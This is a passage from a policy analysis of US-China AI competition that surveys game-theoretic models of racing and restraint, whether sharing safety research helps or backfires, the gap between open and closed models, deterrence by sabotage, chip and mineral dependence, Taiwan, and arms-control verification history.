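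Secrecy weakens that threat. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices, and keep it after the rival starts racing too. At intermediate levels of danger, mutual restraint lasts only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a harsher result for firms that can stop but not restart. If monitoring is too noisy for a firm to see that its rival has stopped and follow in time, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm has too little faith in the other's rationality, every equilibrium ends that way.

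So the value of openness depends partly on whether there is an agreement to enforce. Without one, two rivals may reduce their safety efforts when they learn that they are close in the race, but they need much the same information to detect cheating once they have an agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. This exchange would help prepare for verification, but if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, it could also intensify a close race in the meantime.

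Unlike other kinds of openness, publishing discoveries also closes the gap between competitors. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers an ideal case in which every lab publishes every finding at once. No lab can get ahead and win the prize by rushing, so all the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete. A government that fears military defeat has even less reason than a company to publish everything.

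### When shared safety knowledge backfires

Rivals who won't share capabilities might still share ways to make AI safer, but making a dangerous technology safer also makes it more tempting to use. Suppose a state can deploy a powerful system with a 30% risk of a shared disaster or a weaker one with a 5% risk, and chooses the weaker one. Scientists then halve the risk of the powerful system to 15%, and the state switches to it, tripling the risk it takes.

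*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this effect in a race between two states that gain knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Winning is worth 0, losing −e, where e is the level of enmity, and disaster −1. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. If the risk is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% therefore makes disaster more likely.

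Safety improvements don't encourage more recklessness when rivals are already using their most powerful systems, because they have no riskier option left to take. Stafford and colleagues expect this situation more often between bitter enemies, who deploy dangerous systems because they fear losing. The case for sharing safety research may therefore be strongest between hostile states, even though they are the least inclined to share it.

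When danger deters states from using a technology, a partial improvement in its safety is risky and only a large one clearly helps. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers had so far declined to deploy because a mistake might kill civilians or start a war. They suggest that researchers could sometimes delay sharing small safety advances for such systems, or try to make weaker systems safer so that states prefer those.

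Faster safety research has the opposite effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Suppose the danger is a constant h whenever capability gets ahead of safety. Restraint between level competitors can then last only if

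h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium if h is above (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A danger of 0.3 is too small to support restraint in the first case and large enough to rule out permanent racing in the second.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a safety discovery makes a reckless act less likely to end in disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it raises the speed at which a firm can develop AI safely. Going faster is still dangerous, so a firm has less to gain from exceeding that speed. Real safety research probably has both effects. A better way to contain a misbehaving AI model might encourage a developer to train a risky one it would otherwise have avoided. A reliable test for dangerous behaviour would be better to share if both governments agreed not to deploy AI models that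 failed it.

Safety research may also help an agreement last. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, verified safety research by both sides raises the value of cooperating, and in the main example it extends the agreement from 18.9 months to 25.5. Safety research does less to make an unrestrained race safe. In Gan's separate model of three racing labs, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Requiring each lab to put 25% of its compute into safety, up from 5%, lowers that to 54%. A common limit on the share of compute used to increase capability lowers the chance to 4% and lengthens development from 18 months to 69. These figures come from an assumed scenario, but they suggest that sharing safety methods reduces the risk much less than slowing down does.

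In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the prize for winning is large, it works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Theorists disagree about how the size of the gap between rivals affects the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger is greatest when rivals can see that they are nearly tied. Roussel and colleagues find that mutual racing is most likely near parity, especially when both states are confident that superintelligence is possible. Stafford and colleagues find an exception, in which a laggard that hates losing and has a fair chance of winning may gamble on a technology it barely understands. Catching up would make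 the race safer, because the laggard could then get the same performance from a version it understood better. They compare the laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating.

There is a little behavioural evidence that competitors take more risks when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Governments have advisers, spies and far more to lose, so the result is at best suggestive of how states would behave.

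The usual way to estimate China's position is to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On the index it used, which combines many tests, the average gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. By this measure, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

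Four to ten months is therefore a reasonable range for the gap between models that the public can use. The true gap between the two countries could be smaller, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, or larger, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Each government can test the other's released models but has to rely on spies, leaks or guesswork for the rest. In a theoretical model like Fudenberg and Koh's, this private part of the race matters most.

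The lag in months is also a poor guide to how quickly the follower could catch up if the leader stopped. Gan starts with a follower six months behind, which is within the measured range, and assumes that about 81% of its early progress comes from knowledge spreading from the leader. Much less knowledge spreads once the leader pauses, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's shortage of chips may therefore make an American pause less risky than the small gap between the two countries' models suggests. However, if Gan overestimates how much the follower relies on the leader's knowledge, China could catch up sooner.

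### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The punishment for cheating in most of these models is that the other side starts racing too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a harsher one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, and that knowing this should deter the attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already exists in outline.

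The threats escalate in stages, starting with spying on a rival's projects. A state can then degrade those projects covertly, for instance by hacking a data centre or recruiting an insider to spoil a training run. If that fails, it can move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The proposal requires no signed agreement, which makes it especially attractive to governments that distrust each other's promises.

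In the earlier games, the threat of sabotage lowers T, the payoff from racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, T was 12, mutual restraint was worth 10 and mutual racing 1. If successful sabotage leaves the lone racer with 1, racing alone pays less than mutual restraint when sabotage has more than an 18% chance of success. If dominance is worth 30 instead of 12, the chance has to be above 69%. A modest ability to sabotage may therefore deter a state that expects a modest gain from racing alone, but it may not deter one that expects permanent dominance, which is the case that worries Hendrycks and colleagues most.

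It is doubtful that a state could reach 69%, because it would have to discover the project in time. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders would find it much harder to detect a breakthrough in algorithms or a decision to switch existing chips from serving customers to research. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage for much of this detection. They also suggest that rivals could improve stability by letting AI systems carry out inspections that reveal little beyond what is being checked.

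The effects of sabotage also have to last, but a state can copy a trained model to another site, spread its computing over many buildings and repair the damage. Gan's results on growing compute apply here too, since a project that restarts with more chips will make up lost time faster. Even if sabotage doesn't destroy a project, repeated delays might persuade a government that a rush for dominance would fail. But a state that expects repeated attacks has good reason to hide and harden its data centres, which would make later sabotage harder and the state less willing to accept inspections.

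A more serious objection is that an attack could start a war. For the threat to deter them, American and Chinese leaders would have to believe that a rival might bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed state. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack kills fewer people and looks less like the start of a general war. Covert sabotage is less provocative but easier to mistake for an accident, and a state that doesn't know it has been punished can't learn the intended lesson. The state might also mistake a real accident for an attack.

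Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an act that is hard to mistake. AI improves in steps that may each look like ordinary commercial progress, so there may be no obvious moment when a government begins a bid for dominance. One possible red line is the point at which AI systems do most of the research needed to build their successors, but that too could arrive gradually. A state may therefore attack too late if it waits for certainty, or hit a project that posed no threat if it attacks on suspicion.

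Deterrence of this kind also does little about dangers that build up while both sides advance at similar speeds. If neither gets far enough ahead to alarm the other, neither has a reason to sabotage the other, and both may still lose control of their systems. Governments could widen the threat to cover unsafe development, but they would have to agree on what counts as unsafe. Sabotage may work better as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one. Fudenberg and Koh similarly describe *Superintelligence Strategy* and a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project as outlining how the threat of attacks on data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

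## Theories of economic dependence: when it helps agreement and when it blocks it

Refusing to sell chips or minerals to a state that breaks an agreement is a slower punishment than bombing its data centres, but much less likely to start a war. The United States and China can each do this to the other. Scholars have argued since the 1940s about whether trade makes rivals more cautious or more hostile. They mostly had oil, food and money in mind, but their theories lead to quite different predictions about chips and minerals.

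### Four theories of dependence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman started from Nazi Germany's trade with eastern Europe. Germany bought a large share of what its small neighbours sold, while each of them supplied only a little of what Germany needed. Hirschman argued that this imbalance was itself a source of power, because Germany could stop the trade without much harm to itself and its neighbours couldn't. He called this the influence effect. His supply effect is the use of trade to build up resources and secure reliable suppliers. An essay on interest.co.nz gives current examples of the supply effect, with governments stockpiling rare earths and moving their trade to friendly countries.

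By this reasoning, the value of a trade matters little. American gallium imports are worth little, but they give Beijing leverage because they are hard to replace and China would barely miss the income. Hirschman's *Beyond asymmetry*, a 1978 essay on his early work, adds that the weaker side is usually more attentive to the relationship than the stronger side and works harder to escape it.

*Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), first published in 1977, distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a change abroad hurts a country before it can adjust, and vulnerability is how much it still hurts after the country has adjusted as well as it can. The high European price of gallium shows that Europe is sensitive to Chinese controls, but it is vulnerable only if new refineries and substitutes can't bring the price down again. In *The End of the Long American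 Century* (2025), Keohane and Nye restate their view that the less dependent side has the advantage. They also expected such imbalances to shrink over time. Nye later argued that states with entangled economies and computer systems are less likely to launch cyberattacks, because the damage could spread back to them.

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) think imbalances in economic dependence last. Companies save money by using the same banks, cables or factories as everyone else, so trade comes to run through a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut a rival out (the chokepoint effect). In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines the result as a bargaining advantage, which a government needs to enforce a treaty.

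Farrell and Newman's two main cases are SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT is a messaging system based near Brussels that about 11,000 financial institutions use to arrange payments. The United States could use it both to monitor payments and to exclude institutions, but only when its European allies agreed. It could monitor the internet without their consent, but it lacked the legal means to make companies shut others out. AI chips are closer to the SWIFT case, because the United States depends on the Netherlands for chipmaking machines and on Taiwan for factories. Minerals fit the theory less well. Farrell and Newman exclude markets like oil, where many sellers compete. Gallium refining is concentrated enough to be a chokepoint, but buyers use Chinese gallium mainly because it is cheap, so they could switch suppliers more easily than a chipmaker could replace ASML.

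*When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) argues that states' expectations of future trade affect the risk of war more than their current level of trade does. A dependent state stays moderate while its leaders expect supplies to continue, but it may turn aggressive if they expect to lose them. Its main example is Japan, which went to war in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil.

| | AI chips | Minerals |
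|---|---|---|
| Hirschman | The United States and its allies can win concessions until China finds other suppliers, which it will try hard to do | China can win concessions in return, while buyers stockpile and look for friendlier sellers |
| Keohane and Nye | A cut-off gives lasting power only if Chinese substitutes stay poor | China's power lasts until refineries open elsewhere |
| Farrell and Newman | Washington can watch and exclude buyers if its allies help, but each use drives China to build its own supply chain | China can exclude buyers while refining stays concentrated and its licensing system works |
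| Copeland | China becomes more dangerous if it expects to lose access for good | The United States takes a harder line if it expects shortages to last |

Only Copeland and, briefly, Farrell and Newman discuss chips themselves. The other entries apply each theory's reasoning to a trade it wasn't written for.

Copeland's historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. His book covers 40 great-power crises and wars between 1790 and 1991, and he finds support for his theory in 86.7% of the cases. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Benjamin Fordham objects that this sample leaves out rivals that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela. If trade helped keep them at peace, the sample makes trade look more dangerous than it is. Fordham and Gartzke both see the theory as a version of the older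 idea that states avoid war because they would lose trade.

### How dependence could enforce an agreement

Suppose the United States and China agree on a ceiling for training runs, and each may stop selling critical goods to the other if it catches a violation. The threat deters a government from cheating when

q × D ≥ G

where q is the chance that the other side catches it and cuts it off, D is the loss from the cut-off, and G is the gain from cheating.

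The numbers here and below are only an illustration. Let q be 0.6, D be 10 and G be 5. A government would expect to lose 6 and gain 5 by cheating, so it complies. If its domestic production improves until D, its loss from a cut-off, is only 7, the expected loss falls to 4.2, which is less than the gain from cheating. The agreement fails once D drops below about 8.3.

This condition assumes that a government that cheats keeps the whole gain even if it is caught. If the cut-off stopped the forbidden project in time, the government would gain only when it escaped detection, and the condition would be q × D ≥ (1 − q) × G. With D at 7, the expected loss of 4.2 would exceed the expected gain of 2. But a ban on chip sales doesn't affect chips already installed, and a training run takes only weeks or months, so a ban can punish a violation much more easily than it can interrupt one.

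An agreement also has to deter both governments from violating it. American export controls can't punish an American violation, but China might be able to by restricting mineral exports. Dependence in both directions is therefore more useful than a single powerful chokepoint, which would leave one side relying on the other's good faith.

### Why the threat may fail

A cut-off also hurts the state that imposes it. Chip equipment makers would lose much of their income, and China could retaliate by withholding minerals. So q has to include the chance that the punisher actually imposes the cut-off. An 80% chance of detection and a 75% chance of punishment give the 0.6 in the illustration. If the cheat thinks the other side has only a 50% chance of acting, q falls to 0.4 and even a D of 10 isn't enough. Where an ally controls the chokepoint, two governments must be willing to accept losses.

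Paul Triolo, in the DigiChina forum, thinks both powers have already overused economic dependence as a weapon. He argues that each new control invites retaliation and spreads the damage to companies and allies without producing stable leverage.

A government also can't threaten a penalty that it has already imposed for other reasons. D includes only what the other state still has to lose. If controls meant to slow China's military have already taken away 6 of the 10 points China had to lose, D falls to 4, and with q at 0.6 the expected loss is 2.4. Pham and Scholten (2026) apply the same reasoning to war in *The Chain of Peace*. Citing earlier work by McKinney and Harris, they argue that peacetime restrictions use up penalties that might have deterred an attack.

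Washington could restore its threat to cut off supply by selling China more chips, but only if Beijing is willing to buy them. When the United States offered Nvidia's H200 chips, Lizzi C. Lee told DigiChina, Chinese officials delayed the purchases while they debated whether the chips would deepen China's dependence. China's AI companies wanted the computing power, but security officials saw that each purchase would also give Washington more supply to cut off later.

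Cut-offs also speed up the move to self-sufficiency. Farrell and Newman describe how America's 2018 decision to bar the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its suppliers made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Before the First World War, Germany similarly responded to Britain's control of undersea cables by trying to develop wireless. In the illustration, if D starts at 10 and falls by 5% a year, the agreement fails in the fourth year. If an early punishment raises the rate of decline to 10% a year, the agreement fails in the second.

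Pham and Scholten therefore want narrow controls with a set expiry date and clear conditions for removal. They admit that broad controls gain time and that, by credible assessments, China is not expected to have a working EUV machine before 2030. China was also spending heavily on chips before the strictest controls, so it is hard to tell how much of its progress the controls caused.

### Promises by a state that is growing stronger

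If both governments expect D to keep falling, they know that a promise made today may not suit China later. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explain how this can prevent a deal that both sides would prefer to a conflict. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to use its future strength, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise.

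In a simple example, the United States and China divide 100 points in each of two periods. If the United States confronts China now, it gets 70 points in each period but loses 20 points once, for a total of 120. If it waits, China will be strong enough in the second period to leave it only 15. Even if China gave up all 100 points in the first period, the United States would end up with 115, so it chooses confrontation. Both would do better with a lasting deal that gave the United States 65 points in each period, but China would have no reason to honour it in the second. In Powell's account, the danger comes from large and rapid shifts in power, because a rising state can offer only so much now to make up for what it will take later.

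With AI, each side may think the other is growing stronger. Washington may expect Chinese factories to end its leverage over chips, while Beijing may expect America's much larger stock of compute to produce a lead that China can never close. Both could then see a reason to act before it is too late. The United States also has a commitment problem, since no president can bind the next one to keep selling chips.

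Copeland sees similar reasoning behind Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Gas fields discovered in eastern Ukraine in 2010 could have freed the country from Russian gas and let it compete for European customers. Copeland treats fears about NATO and imperial ambition as the main motives, but he thinks the prospect of losing Russia's leverage over gas supplies strengthened Putin's sense that it was "now or never". A government whose hold on a supply-chain chokepoint is weakening may likewise want to use it while it still works, even if that ends any chance of an agreement.

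Short, renewable agreements may reduce the problem. If each step gives away little, neither government has to put much trust in the other's distant promises. But a short agreement also puts less future trade at risk, which weakens the penalty for breaking it.

### Chips in return for safety commitments

Governments can also offer chips as a reward. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies and modelled loosely on the nuclear non-proliferation system. Its members would make three commitments:

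- They would hold frontier developers in their own countries to common safety standards.
- They would share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer members, through cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity, technical help or cash.
- They would work together to keep high-risk models, and the chips needed to build them, away from non-members.

A central body would set the standards and send inspectors, and members would also assess one another. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. In the enforcement condition, inspections would provide q and expulsion would provide D.

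O'Keefe warns that a state might take rewards such as shared chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and then leave the agreement. Chips in the recipient's own building would keep working after it was expelled, but the owner of rented computing can switch it off the same day. Renting therefore makes the threat of expulsion stronger, but it also makes the recipient's dependence more obvious.

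Extra computing may also help a state cheat. In the illustration, an offer of chips that raises D by 4 adds 2.4 to the expected loss. If the same chips raise the gain from a secret training run by more than 2.4, the offer makes cheating more tempting.

People who want to hold chips back, like Singer, have another reason for caution, because chips remain useful for years even if a government withdraws its promise overnight. CNAS (2025) would enforce the controls more strictly and build data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia only under safeguards that keep them from overtaking the United States in compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) is more willing to bargain. It favours sorting countries into tiers and using chips to win deals with states that lean towards neither power, but it also wants a crackdown on smuggling to China.

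None of these proposals offers China a safety deal, and their conditions mostly concern security and the American lead. Access to American technology does attract some governments. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). But joining a framework is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors examine a country's most valuable AI projects.

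States that would have to comply have objections too. The Biden administration's tiered chip rule of January 2025 capped sales to many friendly countries. Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* reports that critics, including the American chip industry's association, called the rule unrealistic and unenforceable. It also mentions the reaction of Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO allies. O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in poorer countries think nuclear benefit-sharing never lived up to its promises. He also acknowledges that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. In response, he proposes letting recipients shape the benefits from the beginning.

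China's more basic complaint would be that it would depend on a club founded by its rival and its rival's allies, and that expelling the United States from a chip supply that Washington largely controls would be nearly impossible. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. He also notes that China is trying to build an independent chip industry. If it succeeds, expulsion would be a much weaker threat.

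### Does reliance on Taiwan restrain war or invite it?

Taiwan is the most dangerous chokepoint, making more than 90% of leading-edge chips according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*. Many people call its chip industry a "silicon shield" because a war that stopped the factories would hurt both China and the United States.

Copeland thinks the shield works only while China expects to keep buying Taiwanese chips. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China launched missiles and restricted Taiwanese farm goods but left the chip trade alone. He takes this as a sign that dependence on the chips restrained China. But he also reports that two months earlier, a prominent Chinese economist had called for China to seize Taiwan's chip plants if the United States imposed sanctions on it like those on Russia.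 Copeland therefore advised the United States to assure China that it could keep buying Taiwanese chips, even if it could not buy the Dutch machines used to make them.

Pham and Scholten doubt that an invasion of Taiwan could secure TSMC's chips. TSMC relies on Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals, and it can reportedly work with ASML to disable the most advanced machines remotely, so an invader would capture factories that produced nothing. If TSMC needed nothing from abroad, they argue, its factories would be worth capturing. They call this supply network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

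Much of the disagreement is about how much of the lost supply a war could win back. Suppose China would lose 10 units of value without Taiwan's chips and 6 by fighting a war. The war would be worth fighting if victory restored 80% of the supply, because China would recover 8 units, but not if it restored 10%, because China would recover only 1. Conquest was tempting for Japan in 1941 because oil wells can keep pumping for a new owner. Pham and Scholten give good reasons to think that advanced chip factories are closer to the 10% case.

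Pham and Scholten's argument doesn't cover a Chinese attack on Taiwan meant to deny chips to the United States. If China can no longer buy Taiwan's best chips, it has less to lose from their disappearance, while the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute would lose their main source of new chips. Pham and Scholten agree that export controls have left China with less to lose by escalating. They also worry that the United States will be less willing to defend Taiwan if it moves enough production home. They would rather spread some factories among allies than rebuild the whole supply chain in America.

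The United States has tightened its chip controls considerably since Copeland wrote, and China has not invaded Taiwan. That counts only slightly against a strong version of his theory, because the controls left most ordinary chips available and Beijing could still hope to catch up on its own. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the chip industry, so chips can affect when China might attack and how much it would lose without being the main reason for an attack.

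A safety agreement would need a penalty large enough to deter cheating but not so large that China would go to war rather than accept it. Cutting China off completely from Taiwanese chips might exceed that limit. It would also require Taiwan's help, and Feifei Hung pointed out in the DigiChina forum that Taiwan has no seat in the negotiations between Washington and Beijing that increasingly affect its future.

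## The historical record: arms control and technical cooperation between rivals

A threat to stop selling chips deters a state from cheating on an agreement only if its rival is likely to detect the cheating. A government could make detection almost certain by letting its rival's inspectors go anywhere, but governments have hardly ever done so. Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a transparency-security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, because inspectors may also learn how to attack the state they visit.

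### How the trade-off blocks agreements

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly build a new weapon and another may respond by arming or going to war. An agreement saves both the cost of that contest, and the second state can use the saving, S, to reward the first for complying. Let λ (lambda) be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ (tau) the chance that the other side spots one that hasn't succeeded yet. Let G be the gain from having the weapon and k the cost of trying to build it. If a period is too short for discounting to matter, the first state complies when

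(λ + (1 − λ)τ) × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the state's expected gain from cheating. With illustrative values of λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, the chance of detection must be at least 37.5%. If the weapon is worth 50 instead of 30, the chance of detection must be at least 87.5%.

Spies and satellites may be good enough to meet this requirement. If they aren't, the first state has to admit inspectors, who must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Suppose they learn that much once inspections are thorough enough to catch 60% of cheating. In the first example, inspections that catch between 37.5% and 60% would then support an agreement. If they learn that much when inspections catch only 30%, no level of inspection would support one.

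In theory, rivals could always reach an arms control agreement if inspections revealed no other secrets, however tempting it was to cheat. They could allow perfect inspection, which would reveal cheating at once, and the other side could respond just as it would have without an agreement. Distrust alone therefore doesn't explain arms races. With AI, though, a state that had let its research teams disperse during a pause might respond more slowly than one that had never paused.

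Coe and Vaynman tested the theory by looking for evidence of what policymakers believed at the time about cheating, spying and inspection.

| Talks | Could rivals check from outside? | Would inspections expose secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, because ships took years to build, mostly in the open | Not needed | Limits without inspections |
| Air and land forces, same period | No, because civilian factories and conscripts could switch quickly | Yes | No agreement |
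| Long-range missiles, 1972 (SALT I) | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Limits without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, because the launchers were mobile | Yes | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Only slightly, after a redesign | Ban with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No, because Iraq had hidden earlier ones | Yes | No agreement, then war |

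Britain resisted inspections between the wars partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had found out, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein still obstructed visits to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

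The missile talks of the 1980s show that better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The later plan gave inspectors access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

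The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off arose in major contests. It is harder to say how much of that spending the trade-off caused. For example, a United States determined to remove Saddam might have rejected a deal even if inspections had been harmless to him.

### Which technologies states have managed to limit

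Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. Their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues builds on a 2023 study in which they rated 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons on two scales. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and so how many unrelated secrets an inspector might come across. They compared the ratings with the agreements that governments reached or failed to reach.

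| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites: agreements with a wide choice of checks | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements with few or no inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: agreements that often need intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

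Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell the "dead zone". Satellites moved into it during the 1970s, as civilian spacecraft became able to approach other satellites and as businesses and armies came to rely on satellites. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle classed as a weapon, and the United States couldn't find a safe way to prove that it wasn't one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

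Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 both superpowers launched missiles and spacecraft with similar rockets from similar pads, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were still on open pads. Coe and Vaynman credit the success of SALT I to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply, in effect, that American analysts could already find the main Soviet space-launch sites in 1962 but couldn't tell the two programmes apart. Better satellites and the move to silos probably both helped. Neither government had built silos to make arms control easier, so states can make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to distinguish without meaning to.

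Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because the same model can plan deliveries or military supply, and checking it might require access to its code, training data and uses. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspecting a widely used model closely could expose much about the country's economy and armed forces. They would prefer a "cartel" of leading states and companies that makes military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware.

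The evidence for placing AI in the dead zone is indirect. The 2023 study left out technologies whose only military use is to improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as this kind of technology. The dead zone also contains only five cases, which support a warning about AI more than a confident forecast.

### Are the largest training runs different?

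AI in general may be in the dead zone while the largest training projects are not. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) favours checking compute because frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, with the requirement doubling about every six months over the past decade, and because activity on that scale is detectable. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a training cluster is an industrial site with thousands of chips, a large power supply and cooling equipment. In this respect it resembles a missile silo more than software.

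A cluster used to train AI models may also serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of one training run might want records of how the chips are connected and how busy they are, but those records could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power in a crisis. Daley therefore places frontier compute "uneasily between the cases" of missiles and biotechnology.

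A ceiling on all large training runs would avoid part of the problem, because nobody would need to know whether a run was military or civilian. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles to make armoured forces easier to limit, at enormous cost to the civilian economy. A high compute ceiling would affect far fewer people, but it would restrict some of the world's most valuable companies.

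The largest training runs differ from AI in general mainly in being easier to find. They are still deeply integrated with other activities, and finding one doesn't show how dangerous the resulting model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, while AI has no equivalent test for harm. Better algorithms may also let a developer build a dangerous model below a ceiling on training compute, and a finished model can gain new abilities by spending more computation on each answer.

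Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. In a few years, a better AI system may be able to infer a laboratory's plans from records that look harmless today, so a cautious government will hand over less. The other side then has more doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more optimistic about the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors have also had to protect secrets, monitor companies as well as governments, and account for a country's entire stock of dual-use items. The paper's main reservation is that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority and would accept only less costly inspection, though that could change as the danger grew.

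### Rival weapons scientists working together

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides accepted the need for some inspections. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

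A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it went unratified for years because the two sides disagreed about how to measure the blasts. The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, which required a cable within 10 or 15 yards of the blast (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The Soviets preferred to measure tremors from many miles away. CORRTEX brought foreign technicians into a weapons test site, while measuring tremors left the Americans unsure whether a test had exceeded the limit.

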